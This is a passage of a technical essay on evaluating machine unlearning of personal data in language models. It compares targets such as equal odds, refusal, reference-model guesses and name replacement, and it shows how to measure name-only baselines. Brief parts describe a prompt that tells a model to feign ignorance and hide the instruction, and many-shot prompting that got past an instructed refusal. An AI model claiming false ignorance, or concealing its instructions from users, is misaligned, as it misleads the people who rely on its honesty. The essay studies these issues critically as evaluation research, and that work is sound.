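The table applies this rule to the illustrative baselines from earlier, where the name alone gives French a probability of 80% for Marais and 10% for Ceccaldi.

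| Unlearned model's answer | Removal | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Marais: French 80% | No sign of retained knowledge | The true answer remains likely |
| Marais: French 99% | Weak sign of retained knowledge | The true answer is almost certain |
| Ceccaldi: French 10% | No sign of retained knowledge | The true answer is unlikely, but a false one is likely |
| Ceccaldi: French 99% | Strong sign of retained knowledge | The true answer is almost certain |
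| Refusal for either man | No evidence either way | Low for as long as the model refuses |

Unlearning one person's data can only remove what the model learned from it. This may also reduce exposure, as it would for Ceccaldi if the model had known his native language, but it cannot reduce exposure below what can be guessed from the name without going beyond the reference model. Similarly, Jayaraman and Evans point out that withholding data can protect someone from inferences that depend on their own record, but not from inferences based on a pattern in the population. To reduce inferences of the second kind, a developer has to limit access to the model or what it discloses, such as by making it refuse such questions.

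A single score would hide this difference. A model that refuses every question about Marais would appear to have forgotten him, even if all the facts were still in its parameters. The EDPB likewise notes in its opinion that measures applied to outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without reducing the risk of direct extraction from the model.

With both results, the developer can respond accurately to Marais's request by telling him that it found no sign of what the model had learned from his data, and that the model will probably still output that he speaks French, as it would for most men called Jean.

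## Choosing what the unlearned model should answer

An evaluator who accepts that "French" can be a fair guess still has to decide what the unlearned model should answer about Jean Marais. Researchers have trained models towards four different targets. The table applies each one to Jean Morel, an invented person whose name suggests he is French.

| Target | Answer about Morel's first language | What it removes | What it keeps |
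|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 25% for each language | The learned fact and the guess | Nothing that points to one answer |
| Refusal | "I don't know" | The visible answer | Possibly the fact and the guess, out of sight |
| The reference model's guess | French 80%, Italian 10%, Spanish 5%, English 5% | The learned fact | The guess |
| The original model's answer with the name replaced | Depends on the replacement name | The learned fact | The guess, if the new name suggests the same origin |

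### Equal odds for every answer

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, train a model to give every choice in a multiple-choice question the same probability. Their method, DF-MCQ, uses 300 to 400 automatically written questions about each person to be forgotten. It needs no answer key, because the target is the same whichever choice is right. The model is also trained to reproduce its original probabilities on questions about 100 celebrities, so that it doesn't give equal probabilities on questions about everyone.

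Sun and colleagues tested this on ten people from WPU, a set of questions about little-known people with Wikipedia pages. Before unlearning, a Llama 3.1 model answered 74% of five-choice questions about them correctly. Afterwards it got 19% right, about chance, and its entropy over the five choices reached the maximum, 2.32 bits. It also refused to answer 93% of open-ended questions. They take refusal as a sign that the knowledge is gone, but they had adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, so the high refusal rate is partly a result of that tuning.

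They define successful unlearning as leaving the model as uncertain as the reference model, which was trained without the fact. But they train the model to give every answer equal odds, which meets that definition only if neither the name nor the question makes one answer more likely than another.

Suppose the question is which of 195 countries someone was born in. Equal odds give an entropy of log₂ 195, or 7.6 bits. A name that puts 80% on one country and 5% on each of four others gives

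0.80 × 0.32 + 4 × 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.1 bits.

Forgetting alone can't make the model more uncertain than the name-only baseline, so forcing equal odds adds 6.5 bits of unwarranted uncertainty. If the name points to the right country, the probability of the true answer drops from 80% to 0.5%, which is 7.3 bits below the baseline. A model trained this way would assign equal probability to a man called Jean coming from Tuvalu or from France.

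The difference is smaller on a multiple-choice question. If the five choices are the five countries the name suggests, equal odds add only 1.2 bits more than they should. But equal odds can be wrong even when the name gives no clue, since a model with no information about a particular Frenchman should still assign a higher probability to Paris as his birthplace than to a particular village.

Sun and colleagues partly concede this point. When they forced the unlearned model to answer yes or no, it said "yes" to 78% of the true statements about the ten people, and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. They call this close to random, apart from "inevitable priors", and mention that names may suggest nationalities. That explanation is reasonable, but without a name-only baseline they could not tell a guess from the name apart from retained knowledge. The difference between true and false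 statements is also uncertain, since there were only 23 true statements and the model said "yes" to 75% and 69% of two further sets of false ones.

Some methods push the probability of the true answer even lower. *LEMUR* (Zhong, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reason about images, and defines unlearning as making answers about the forgotten subject as inaccurate as possible. When its system detects that the model is about to reveal a protected fact, it deletes the words that express the fact and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Applied to Jean Morel's baseline, this step would delete French and leave Italian at 50%, Spanish at 25% and English at 25%. (The full method also steers the model towards phrases such as "I'm not sure".) This is a clear case of over-suppression. It may even reveal the fact, because a user who notices that the model never gives the obvious answer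 for one particular Jean can work out why.

### Refusing to answer

A popular choice is to have the model refuse. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea", and also reports complete forgetting with "Don't know that". *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws from a pool of 100 refusal phrases so that the model doesn't learn only one. The simplest version needs no training. As a baseline, *Cortex* (2026) uses a standing instruction that lists ten people, including Confucius and Paris Hilton, and tells the model to feign complete ignorance of them and never reveal the instruction.

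The main argument for refusal is honesty. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses a prompt stating that admitting uncertainty is always better than giving false information, and then trains the model's internal activity towards patterns associated with refusal. Honesty is a good argument against inventing a biography but a weaker one against guessing, since "I don't know him, but the name sounds French" is also honest, and more useful than a refusal. A refusal that claims ignorance is dishonest if the model still has the facts.

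A refusal is also weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instructed a Llama 2 model to answer as if it had never known certain people. It scored 83 on a scale where 100 means that no correct information came out. When they preceded the real question with up to 100 examples of answered questions about other people, the score dropped to 5. The instruction had hidden the facts without removing them. Training a model to refuse can hold up much better, as it did in the same test, but an evaluator can learn this only by trying to get past the refusal.

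Refusal can also spread to other subjects. After JensUn training, the model refused or repeated refusal words in 4.2% of 4,000 answers to questions close to the forgotten topics. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. A model trained to refuse questions about one Jean might start refusing questions about other people named Jean.

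A model can refuse or guess depending on how the question is put. In open conversation, a reference model might well say that it has no information about Jean Marais. If a user insists on a one-word answer, it will probably say "French". An evaluator can therefore accept a refusal to an open question, but still needs target probabilities for when the model has to choose.

Scoring rules affect how developers train an unlearned model to answer. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) instructs a language model to mark a response "remembered" whenever it contains the true answer, so a lucky guess would count as a leak. Liu and colleagues penalise guesses in two ways. A correct guess lowers their privacy score, and any specific answer, right or wrong, lowers their measure of avoiding fabrication, which is the share of answers that admit ignorance. Such rules give developers a strong reason to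 train models not to guess. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) is more lenient. It tests whether a model can still name a person in a photograph, and counts a wrong name as a hallucination only if the model gives exactly one name and does so confidently. A similar rule for biographical questions would let a model guess as long as it said that it was guessing.

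### The reference model's guess

The third target follows directly from the definition of unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, ask what a model "that has not been trained on the Harry Potter books" would predict for each next word, and call the answer the generic prediction. This prediction is difficult to obtain without retraining. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses a separate model, ICLM-7B, whose training data did not include the novels. The training data of such a model may still include other text about Harry Potter, and its associations with names may differ from those of the model under test.

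Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, avoid the need for a second model by limiting how much uncertainty unlearning may add. They work with image classifiers, and divide what a classifier has learned about a set of images into two parts:

information about these images = global information + information specific to these images

Global information comes from features that the images share with others, such as the body shape of cats, while specific information comes from details such as one cat's fur pattern. Unlearning should remove only the specific information. The same distinction applies to names, though Spartalis and colleagues don't discuss them. That Jean is usually a French name is global information, while the facts in Jean Marais's biography are specific to him.

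The two parts are hard to measure directly, so they use accuracy as a substitute. The unlearned model should be as accurate on the forget set as the original model is on similar images it has never seen. This turns the accuracy floor into a training rule. In the earlier example of 100 people with names like Jean Morel, forgetting should stop when the score has dropped from 100 to 80.

LoTUS enforces the rule with a teacher and a student, both of which start as copies of the original model. The student learns from a blurred version of the teacher's probabilities. A number called the temperature, τ, controls the blurring. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities and values below 1 sharpen them. After each round of training, LoTUS sets

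τ = exp(α × (student's accuracy on the forget set − teacher's accuracy on unseen data)),

with α = 2 in the experiments. In the same example, the temperature starts at exp(2 × 0.20), or about 1.5. If the student overshoots and gets only 70 right, it falls to about 0.8, and the teacher's sharper answers pull the student back up. The method also adds random noise to the teacher's scores, because flattening alone seldom changes which answer comes first.

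Spartalis and colleagues compared LoTUS with eight other methods, mostly by how far each one's results were from a retrained model's, averaged over four accuracy measures. When they removed 10% of the Tiny-ImageNet training images from a Vision Transformer, the difference was 1.5 percentage points for LoTUS and 29 for random labelling, which raises uncertainty without a limit. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were much closer, at 1.25 points for LoTUS and 1.75 for random labelling. With ResNet18, an older type of network, LoTUS was 12 to 17 points away from retraining on three datasets.

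They also warn of the Streisand effect, in which unlearning makes the forgotten examples easier to spot. This seems a serious objection to using equal odds when the model has to forget a person. If a model guesses a nationality for every other Jean but gives one Jean equal odds of every nationality, an outsider can tell that somebody asked the developer to forget him.

The accuracy rule doesn't guarantee matching uncertainty, because a model that gives French a probability of 99% for every Jean gets the same 80 right as one that gives it 80%. The comparison group also has to resemble the people being forgotten. Spartalis and colleagues found that artificially generated images worked about as well as real ones, which suggests that invented people with suitable names might work for language models. But results from image classifiers alone don't show that the method would preserve a name-based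 guess.

### Does ignorance mean maximum entropy?

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) make the most recent case for raising entropy. (Staufer's paper on erasure requests has almost the same title.) Their method, KARU, focuses on the words that express a fact, such as "Carrie" in an answer about Stephen King's first published novel. It rewards the model for refusal words, penalises it for words that express the forgotten fact, and raises the entropy of its predictions where those words would appear.

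They write that the model's probabilities at those points should ideally match the reference model's. Since the reference model is unavailable, they looked for a sign of ignorance that doesn't require it. They had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, write 50 questions and answers about fictitious facts, then compared the original model's predictions for these with its predictions for 50 real facts.

| Average over the predictions | Real facts | Fictitious facts |
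|---|---:|---:|
| Entropy, converted to bits | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 68% | 25% |
| Probability of the five likeliest tokens together | 89% | 51% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that high entropy can stand in for the reference model's answer. The comparison shows that a model is usually less certain about facts it has never learned, but it does not support maximizing entropy. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the maximum is 17 bits. The model reached only a third of that on facts that GPT-5.5 had made up, and it still gave a single token a quarter of the probability on average. If these questions show how an ignorant model behaves, the target should be around 5.7 bits, which calls for a limit like the one in LoTUS. KARU's entropy term has no such limit.

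The averages also do not carry over to attributes that a name suggests. The paper does not divide the 50 questions by attribute, but its published figures allow a rough check. The most likely token had a mean probability of 25%, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If there was one prediction per question, at most two of the 50 could have had a probability of 80% or more, because a third would have made the standard deviation larger. The model could therefore answer few, if any, of the test questions as confidently as it could guess Jean Morel's language.

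For such a question, entropy can mislead. Jean Morel's baseline has an entropy of about 1 bit, and the country example has 1.1. Both are below the average of 2.0 bits that Xu and colleagues found for real facts. An evaluator who judged by their averages would conclude that the model remembered a man it had never read about. A proper test of the principle would repeat the comparison separately for attributes such as native language and birth town, using fictitious people whose names suggest an origin.

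KARU suppresses answers effectively. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people such as Stephen King, one version lowered the overlap with the true answers from 76.9 to 22.6, compared with 32.5 for the method it builds on. The benchmark has no name-only baseline, so we cannot tell how much of the reduction went beyond forgetting. The entropy term may also impair knowledge of neighbouring facts. When the researchers added it to this version, the score on those facts fell from 70.4 to 65.3, though giving them more weight in training brought it back to 71.1.

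### Answering as if about someone else

Eldan and Russinovich approximated a model ignorant of the novels more directly by giving Harry Potter another name and having the original model continue the text. They had first considered gradient ascent on the novels. But in a sentence such as "Hello. My name is Harry", that would penalize the model for correctly following "my name is" with a name. In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, it would gradually lower the probability of "Ron" until the model produced "Hermione" instead.

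Their method therefore supplies a plausible alternative for each word. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and gave each an ordinary replacement, such as "Jon" for "Harry", "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model predicted each next word in the altered text, and the researchers then trained it to make the same predictions on the original text. The aim was to stop the model associating Harry Potter with magic while leaving the name intact.

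They combined this with a second source of generic predictions. They trained a copy of the model further on the novels and noted which words became more likely. If *v* is a model's list of scores for possible next words, then

*v*(generic) = *v*(original) − α × max(0, *v*(further trained) − *v*(original)).

Words that become more likely with extra reading lose points, and the rest keep their scores.

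Before unlearning, the Llama 2 model gave "magic" a probability of 22% as the next token after "Harry Potter studies". After 120 training steps, the probability was zero. When asked who Harry Potter was, the unlearned model answered that he was a "British actor, writer, and director". The profession is wrong, but "British" could be either a guess from the name or a remnant of the books or of articles about the films, and one answer isn't enough to tell which.

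Other researchers found the removal incomplete or its results inconsistent. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), whose subtitle says that removing Harry Potter "is harder than reported", appeared within months. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists answers in which the unlearned model denied that a book series called "Harry Potter" existed, said in another answer that Rowling had not written it, and called one of the novels a mystery by Chris Moriarty.

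### A causal account of replacing the name

Liu and colleagues explain why replacing a name should work and how to do it better. They also narrow the task so that, given a Wikipedia page about the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, the model should forget him but still know where the town of Rantzau is.

They describe the situation with three variables: the text so far (*X*), the next word (*Y*) and the facts about the person (*E*). The facts influence both the text that someone writes about Wattenbach and the words that follow, so they create a link between *X* and *Y* that the model has learned. To remove it, Liu and colleagues use the backdoor formula from causal statistics:

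*p*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σₑ *p*(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *E* = *e*) · *p*(*E* = *e*)

do(*X* = *x*) means that we set the text to *x* ourselves, so it carries no information about the facts. We imagine Wattenbach with every possible biography *e*, predict the next word under each, and average the predictions, weighting each by how common its biography is.

A language model has learned only one biography for Wattenbach, but it can borrow other people's. For each replacement name, the method takes three steps:

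1. Change "Wilhelm Wattenbach" in the text to another name, such as "Paul Marston".
2. Have the original model predict the next word, with an added instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston.
3. Wherever the model predicts "Paul Marston", change the name back to "Wilhelm Wattenbach".

The researchers repeat this for 20 names, average the 20 lists of probabilities, and train the model to reproduce the average when it reads the original text. The third step, which Eldan and Russinovich's method lacks, keeps the model from answering about the replacement person instead. In a test that skipped this step and replaced Dany Robin with Donald Trump, the model gave Trump's birth name when asked for Robin's.

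#### How the 20 names wash out the guess

GPT-4 made up the replacement names. Six look German, six English, two Italian, and one each French, Spanish, Greek, Swedish, Hebrew and Arabic. Averaging over such a list removes most of what the forgotten person's own name suggests.

To see how much, suppose there are nine possible first languages, one for each of these origins, and the model gives a probability of 80% to the language a name suggests and 2.5% to each of the other eight. These figures are invented, but the mix of names is the real one.

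| Target for a man with a French name | French | German | Entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Name-only baseline | 80% | 2.5% | 1.3 bits |
| Average over Liu and colleagues' 20 names | 6.4% | 26% | 2.9 bits |
| Average over 20 French names | 80% | 2.5% | 1.3 bits |
| Equal odds | 11% | 11% | 3.2 bits |

The mixed list produces almost as much uncertainty as equal odds, but makes French even less likely. It makes German four times as likely as French because it contains six German names and one French one. The unlearned model would therefore keep some of its guess that a German such as Wattenbach is German, but lose the corresponding guess for a Frenchman.

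This happens partly because Liu and colleagues' formula gives every person's biography the same weight, whatever the person's name. But a name is evidence about a biography, because most men called Jean Morel grew up speaking French. To keep the guess, we would replace *p*(*E* = *e*) with *p*(*E* = *e* | name), which gives more weight to the biographies of people with similar names. In practice, that means choosing replacement names of the same origin, which for Jean Morel could be little-known or invented French men's names. The model would then draw on biographies that differ in birth town and career but mostly agree on the language.

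The replacement names have to match every clue in the original name. Ordinary French names would be wrong for Daniel Ceccaldi because they would give "French" a probability of about 80%, while his own name justifies 10%. The unlearned model would then be 3 bits above the baseline and appear to have retained knowledge of him. His replacements should combine French first names with Italian-sounding surnames.

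Liu and colleagues already follow this principle for books. In their tests on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, they replace the title "Shale Stories" with "Slate Tales" so that the model can still infer that the book is about rock. They say that the model should not forget knowledge suggested by a title. They don't do the same for the authors' names, for which they again use the mixed list.

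Sun and colleagues' version of name replacement shows how bad the results of a mismatch can be. They generated passages about unrelated people and inserted the name of the person to forget. Their unlearned model then gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' own model, trained with a single replacement name, described Varchi as "Swiss-Italian". That may be a guess from his name, but the Wikipedia text used in training also contains clues to his origin that remain after the name is changed.

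#### Admitting ignorance or matching the retrained model

Liu and colleagues report that on WPU, their 20-name method answered over 90% of questions about forgotten people by indicating that the information was unavailable. The model had not been trained on refusals, which seem to result from averaging its predictions across the names. Suppose that under each of 20 names, the model assigns 80% probability to a different birth town and 10% to "I don't know". After averaging, each town has 4% and "I don't know" still has 10%, making it the most likely answer.

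To test the effect, they varied the number of names, with 30 runs for each number. More names gave more admissions of ignorance and fewer erratic results. The advantage was not always large. In a comparison meant to check GPT-4's scoring, the model refused 84% of questions with 20 names and 82% with one, against 49% for the researchers' reconstruction of the original Harry Potter method. (Sun and colleagues' variant refused only 9%, which probably says more about their different procedure and newer model than about name replacement in general.)

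The preference was reversed on TOFU, where forget quality measures how hard it is to tell the unlearned model's answers from a retrained model's. In the test of forgetting 10% of the authors, using one replacement name came closer to retraining than using 20 did. The 20-name model gave the true answer and similar false ones nearly equal probabilities, whereas the retrained model often gave some answers much higher probabilities than others, although it had never been trained on text about these authors. This agrees with the 25% probability that Xu and colleagues found for the most likely token on fictitious facts. Both results show that a model can favour one answer without having learned the fact.

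Liu and colleagues present the number of names as a way to choose between these goals. Closeness to the retrained model matters more for judging whether a guess is retained knowledge. But a single name has its own origin, so a French name would suit Jean Morel but "Paul Marston" would not.

Matching the names might make the choice unnecessary. With 20 French names, the borrowed biographies would share a language but have different birth towns. By the same arithmetic as before, the average would favour "French" for the language and "I don't know" for the town, which is close to what a well-informed stranger would say about Jean Morel. Liu and colleagues did not try this. Their model also had to apply what it learned from Wikipedia passages to direct questions, and it could still lose the guess at that step.

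## Measuring what the name alone gives away

The probabilities for Jean Morel, 80% French and 10% Italian, are invented. To judge a real model, an evaluator has to measure such probabilities. The table lists four ways to do this, from the strongest to the easiest. The order is inferred from how the methods work, not taken from a study.

| Source of the baseline | Cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
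| A reference model trained without the forget set | Another training run | Results vary between runs, and the retained text may contain the same fact |
| The original model, asked about invented people with similar names | A few hundred questions | A real person may have the name, or the name may be a stronger or weaker clue |
| A separate classifier that sees only the name | A labelled list of names and a short training run | Its guesses may differ from the language model's |
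| Population statistics for the name | Looking up a table | The table may describe the wrong population or omit the name |

### Training a reference model

A benchmark built on invented people makes it practical to train a reference model. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. To get the original model, they fine-tuned existing language models (trained them a little further) on all 4,000 pairs. For the reference model, they fine-tuned another copy on only the retained authors, leaving out 2, 10 or 20.

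Even this shorter training run is slow compared with unlearning. Savelli and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on FAME, their benchmark of invented actors. Retraining a small Llama model took 3 to 22 times as long as unlearning the same people, and retraining a model three times the size took 7 to 42 times as long.

One reference model may not be enough. Maini and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same retained data with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer. A careful evaluator would train several reference models and report the range of probabilities.

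Fine-tuning also differs from how a model learns about most real people, which happens during its main training (pretraining). Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) offer a closer match in *Hubble*. They pretrained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on the same text, up to 500 billion tokens, and inserted extra documents for only one model in each pair. Some of these were artificial biographies with nine attributes. The researchers drew each nationality at random and then chose a name to suit it, so a name could give away the nationality but not another attribute, a long random identifier.

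A developer who wants to remove all the insertions can use the model trained without them as a reference. That model is only an approximate reference for removing a few biographies and keeping the rest, because it was trained on none of them. But Wei and colleagues also randomly assigned each biography to appear between 0 and 256 times. The biographies that appeared zero times describe people absent from the model's training text, chosen in the same way as those included, so an evaluator can measure a baseline without a second model. These models are still much smaller than commercial ones, and were trained on a thirtieth as many tokens as Llama 3, which used 15 trillion.

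### Names that give away a birthplace

The names of TOFU's fictional authors suggest their birthplaces by design. Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' professions, and told it to invent a name "based on place born, gender, and year of birth".

TOFU fixed attributes of its invented authors, such as birthplace, to keep outside knowledge out of the data. In an early draft with 50 authors and no fixed attributes, GPT-4 had put most births in the 1970s and filled the book titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers". Fixing the attributes made the profiles more varied. But asking for a name that suits the birthplace brought in another kind of outside knowledge, because any model trained on a wide range of text can guess the birthplace from the name.

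Two published examples show how easy it can be to guess a birthplace from a name. Hsiao Yun-Hwa was born in Taipei, and Elvin Mammadov comes from Baku. Mammadov is a common Azerbaijani surname, and the spelling "Hsiao" is typical of Taiwan, where mainland China would use "Xiao". Both cities are capitals, so a model that guesses the country and then names its best-known city gets the answer right. The fathers' professions, civil engineer and paramedic, are much harder to guess from the names.

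Some TOFU questions state the author's birthplace or home city, so they can't test whether a model can guess it from the name. One question gives Taipei, the date of birth and the genre, and asks for the author's full name. Another asks how Mammadov's "home city, Baku" inspired him. To measure a name-based guess, the evaluator has to give only the name and ask, for example, where Hsiao Yun-Hwa was born.

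### Correct answers from a model that never saw the authors

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, measured how often TOFU's reference model gives away facts about the forgotten authors. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 authors. GPT-4o judged whether each answer revealed information that someone could not guess from the question alone.

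The original model revealed such information in 98.25% of its answers. The reference model did so in 23.75%, or 95 of the 400, although it had never been trained on these authors. An evaluator who expects zero would therefore count 95 leaks against a perfect unlearning method.

Six of the seven unlearning methods in the study scored lower than the reference model, from 12.75% down to zero. The seventh, which instructs the model to behave as if it knows nothing about the subject, scored 58.5%. Kim and colleagues' own method, CURE, checks a draft answer against a list of forbidden facts and rewrites it if necessary. It scored 2.25%. They acknowledge that CURE may not behave as the reference model would, but argue that low leakage is the more practical goal. That is a defensible aim for reducing exposure, but the lowest score does not show that a method removed the knowledge most accurately.

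The method that scored zero, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data, shows why. Kim and colleagues measured the average per-token probability that the reference model assigned to each method's answers. It was 0.6% for this method's answers, compared with 86% for the reference model's own.

#### Why the reference model is often right

Kim and colleagues suggest that the reference model can infer some facts because the forgotten authors resemble the retained ones, especially after fine-tuning on such a specialised dataset. Their examples support this:

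- Asked whether Aysha Al-Hashim wrote in other genres, the reference model correctly answered "historical fiction" and added a remark about her parents' professions, which are part of every TOFU profile.
- It correctly answered that nobody had adapted Adib Jarrah's books for the screen, which is the safest guess about an obscure author.
- Asked how Baku inspired Mammadov, it mentioned the city's rich history and diverse culture, which anyone could write about most capital cities.

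The last answer should arguably not count as a leak under the study's own rule, so 23.75% may be somewhat too high.

None of the published examples requires a guess from a name. Names probably account for some of the other correct answers, but the study does not measure how many. The instructions for GPT-4o, the judge, make that number harder to work out because they allow plausible guesses but list cities missing from the question as an example of a leak. GPT-4o might therefore excuse "Taiwan" as a guess from the name Hsiao Yun-Hwa but count "Taipei" as a leak.

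In a second test, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions without the authors' names, for example by asking about "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". The original model then revealed the facts in 15.6% of its answers and the reference model in 3.6%. The reference model's rate was therefore 23% of the original's, compared with 24% when the questions included the names. This suggests that names contributed little, but the evidence is weak because the rewritten questions often include the nationality that a name would have suggested.

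A more direct test would replace the name in each question with one of a different origin and ask the reference model again. Answers that are still correct must come from the wording or from patterns in the dataset, while answers that were correct only with the original name probably came from the name.

### Correcting the comparison without a reference model

Often no reference model exists. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, consider a developer who fine-tunes an openly available model on private data and later has to remove some of it. They compare the unlearned model with that open model before fine-tuning (the base model).

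The base model has never seen the forget set, but it hasn't seen the retained data either. It would therefore differ from the unlearned model even if the forgetting were perfect. To estimate this difference, Miao and colleagues use a validation set of similar questions that played no part in the fine-tuning. Their method has five steps:

1. Reduce each true answer to its decisive words. "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer" becomes "civil engineer".
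2. Record the probability that each of the two models gives to those words, for both the forget set and the validation set.
3. For each set, find the distance *S* between the two models' scores. *S* is the largest gap between the shares of scores that fall at or below any given value.
4. Subtract the distance on the validation set from the distance on the forget set, stopping at zero:
 *S*(corrected) = *S*(forget) − min(*S*(validation), *S*(forget))
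5. Convert the result into a *p*-value, which is close to 1 when the remaining difference could easily be chance.

Suppose the distance is 0.45 on the forget set and 0.15 on the validation set. The corrected distance is 0.30, and with 400 scores from each model the *p*-value is far below one in a trillion, so the model has not forgotten. If the forget-set distance were 0.17, the corrected distance would be 0.02 and the *p*-value would be close to 1.

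Miao and colleagues checked the correction against real reference models, using 100 random validation sets of 400 questions. They applied it to a model that had forgotten nothing and to one that had never seen the forget set. One of the 200 results for the small model Phi-1.5 was inconsistent with the reference model's, and none of those for Llama 2 were. But these are the two easiest cases, and the check did not include a model that had forgotten half the facts.

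The correction should also remove most name-based guesses, although the study doesn't discuss them. The base model already associates Mammadov with Azerbaijan, so the guess appears on both sides of the comparison. If fine-tuning strengthens such guesses, the validation set should show that too, as long as its names are equally informative.

A good result is less conclusive than a bad one. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality:

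*S*(base, unlearned) ≤ *S*(base, reference) + *S*(reference, unlearned)

Even if the validation set estimates the middle term perfectly, subtracting it gives at most the distance we want, and possibly much less. *S* also doesn't measure direction. If fine-tuning made true answers more likely on the validation set and unlearning made them less likely on the forget set by the same distance, the corrected value would be zero and we would miss the over-suppression.

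The method gives one verdict for a whole forget set, but an evaluator could apply the same idea to one person. Suppose the base model gives the answer "French" a 70% probability for Jean Morel, and fine-tuning raises that probability from 70% to 80% for people with similar names who were not in the data. His baseline would then be 80%. This doesn't work for Jean Marais, because the base model was probably trained on text about him.

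### Asking the original model about invented people

For a real person who appeared in the pretraining data, the most practical baseline is the original model's answers to the same question about invented people with similar names. Saynova and colleagues used invented names this way to study guesses, though not to judge unlearning.

FAME offers some evidence that the substitution works. Savelli and colleagues kept a group of invented actors out of all training and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct answer. The smaller original model scored 29.0 on these unseen actors, and the reference model scored 29.2 on the actors to be forgotten. For the larger model, the scores were 28.2 and 29.2. These averages cover 20 topics, including phone numbers, so they don't show that the guesses about nationality or birthplace also match.

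The procedure below is a proposal based on the problems described so far.

1. Match the person's sex and the origin of each part of the name, as for the replacement names used in training. The invented names should also suit the person's generation and be about as common as the real one.
2. Check that no real person bears the name. Search Wikidata, the web and, where possible, the training text. Software-generated names often fail this check. FAME's Monica Hughes shares her name with a Canadian author of science fiction for young readers, and TOFU's Elvin Mammadov shares his with an Azerbaijani footballer. A search can't rule out every private individual, so also ask the model for the invented person's birth town and profession. If it gives the same specific answers with high confidence however the question is worded, discard the name.
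3. Use the same prompt and answer options, and change only the name. If the question calls Marais an actor, the invented people must be actors too. The options matter because they can give away the answer. In an example from Miao and colleagues, a question asks how a father influenced his daughter's books on leadership, and only one of the four options, "practical examples of leadership", sounds like something a biography would include.
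4. Average the probabilities over many names. If the probability of French typically varies by 15 percentage points from one name to the next, the average over 50 names has a standard error of about 2 points.
5. Report the spread as well as the average. Suppose the average for French is 80%, but nine out of ten names fall between 60% and 93%. An unlearned model that gives French 90% for Marais is then within the normal range for a stranger, even though it is above the average.

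The evaluator should ask the original model these questions, because unlearning may have damaged the associations that the baseline is meant to measure. Asking the unlearned model the same questions can reveal such damage. If the original model gives "French" a probability of 80% for invented people with French names and the unlearned model gives it 40%, the method has weakened the guess for everyone with a French name.

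The original model's guesses reflect whatever it learned about names from the forget set. If that set contains most of the people with a rare surname, the baseline will favour the forgotten answer slightly too much, and a reference model would be worth the extra effort.

### Forcing a choice when the model refuses

If the unlearned model answers "I don't know", there is nothing to compare with the baseline. Refusal can also hide knowledge the model retains. When Savelli and colleagues trained the smaller model to refuse, its score on the forgotten actors fell from 79.5 to 0.1. But a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether particular data were used in training, still scored 0.91, compared with 0.94 on the original model and 0.50, which is chance level, on the reference model.

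An evaluator therefore needs forced-choice scores as well as free answers. Maini and colleagues use a suitable formula for their questions about real authors and world facts, though not for the forget set. If *a*₁ is the true answer to question *q* and the options are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the score is

*P*(*a*₁ | *q*) / Σᵢ *P*(*a*ᵢ | *q*).

The forced-choice score is the true answer's share of the total probability that the model gives to all the options. Suppose an unlearned model gives "I don't know" a 98% probability when asked about Jean Morel. The remaining 2% consists of 1.6% for French, 0.2% for Italian, and 0.1% each for Spanish and English. The score for French is then 80%, the same as the baseline. If French had 1.98% instead and the other languages shared 0.02%, the score would be 99%, but a user would see the same refusal.

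Long answers tend to get lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the options should be similar in length, or the model should choose between letters that label them. Models can also favour an option because of its position, but changing the order between runs evens this out. Some commercial systems don't show probabilities, in which case the evaluator can ask for a one-word answer many times and count the results. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points.

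Free answers are still necessary because they show what an ordinary user would learn. The evaluator should collect both free answers and forced choices for the invented people as well, since a baseline from forced choices is a poor measure of how often the model would guess when it doesn't have to.

### Classifiers and name statistics

One clear advantage of a separate classifier over a language model is that its developer can make sure it was never trained on the person in question, by removing that name from a fairly short training list. A letter-sequence classifier like Inoshita's would be enough.

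The disadvantage is that the evaluator measures the classifier's guess, not the language model's. Suppose the classifier gives French 50% for Jean Morel, while the language model would give it 80% for any stranger with such a name. An unlearned model that has forgotten everything about him would then score 0.68 bits above the baseline. A classifier that is more confident than the language model causes the opposite error and hides retained knowledge.

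Population statistics have the same weakness and a few others. A census may record how many people with a surname belong to each ethnic group but not which language they speak. The figures for "Lee" depend heavily on whether the table covers Korea or the United States, and a rare surname may not appear at all. A language model also learns from text that heavily overrepresents famous people relative to the population.

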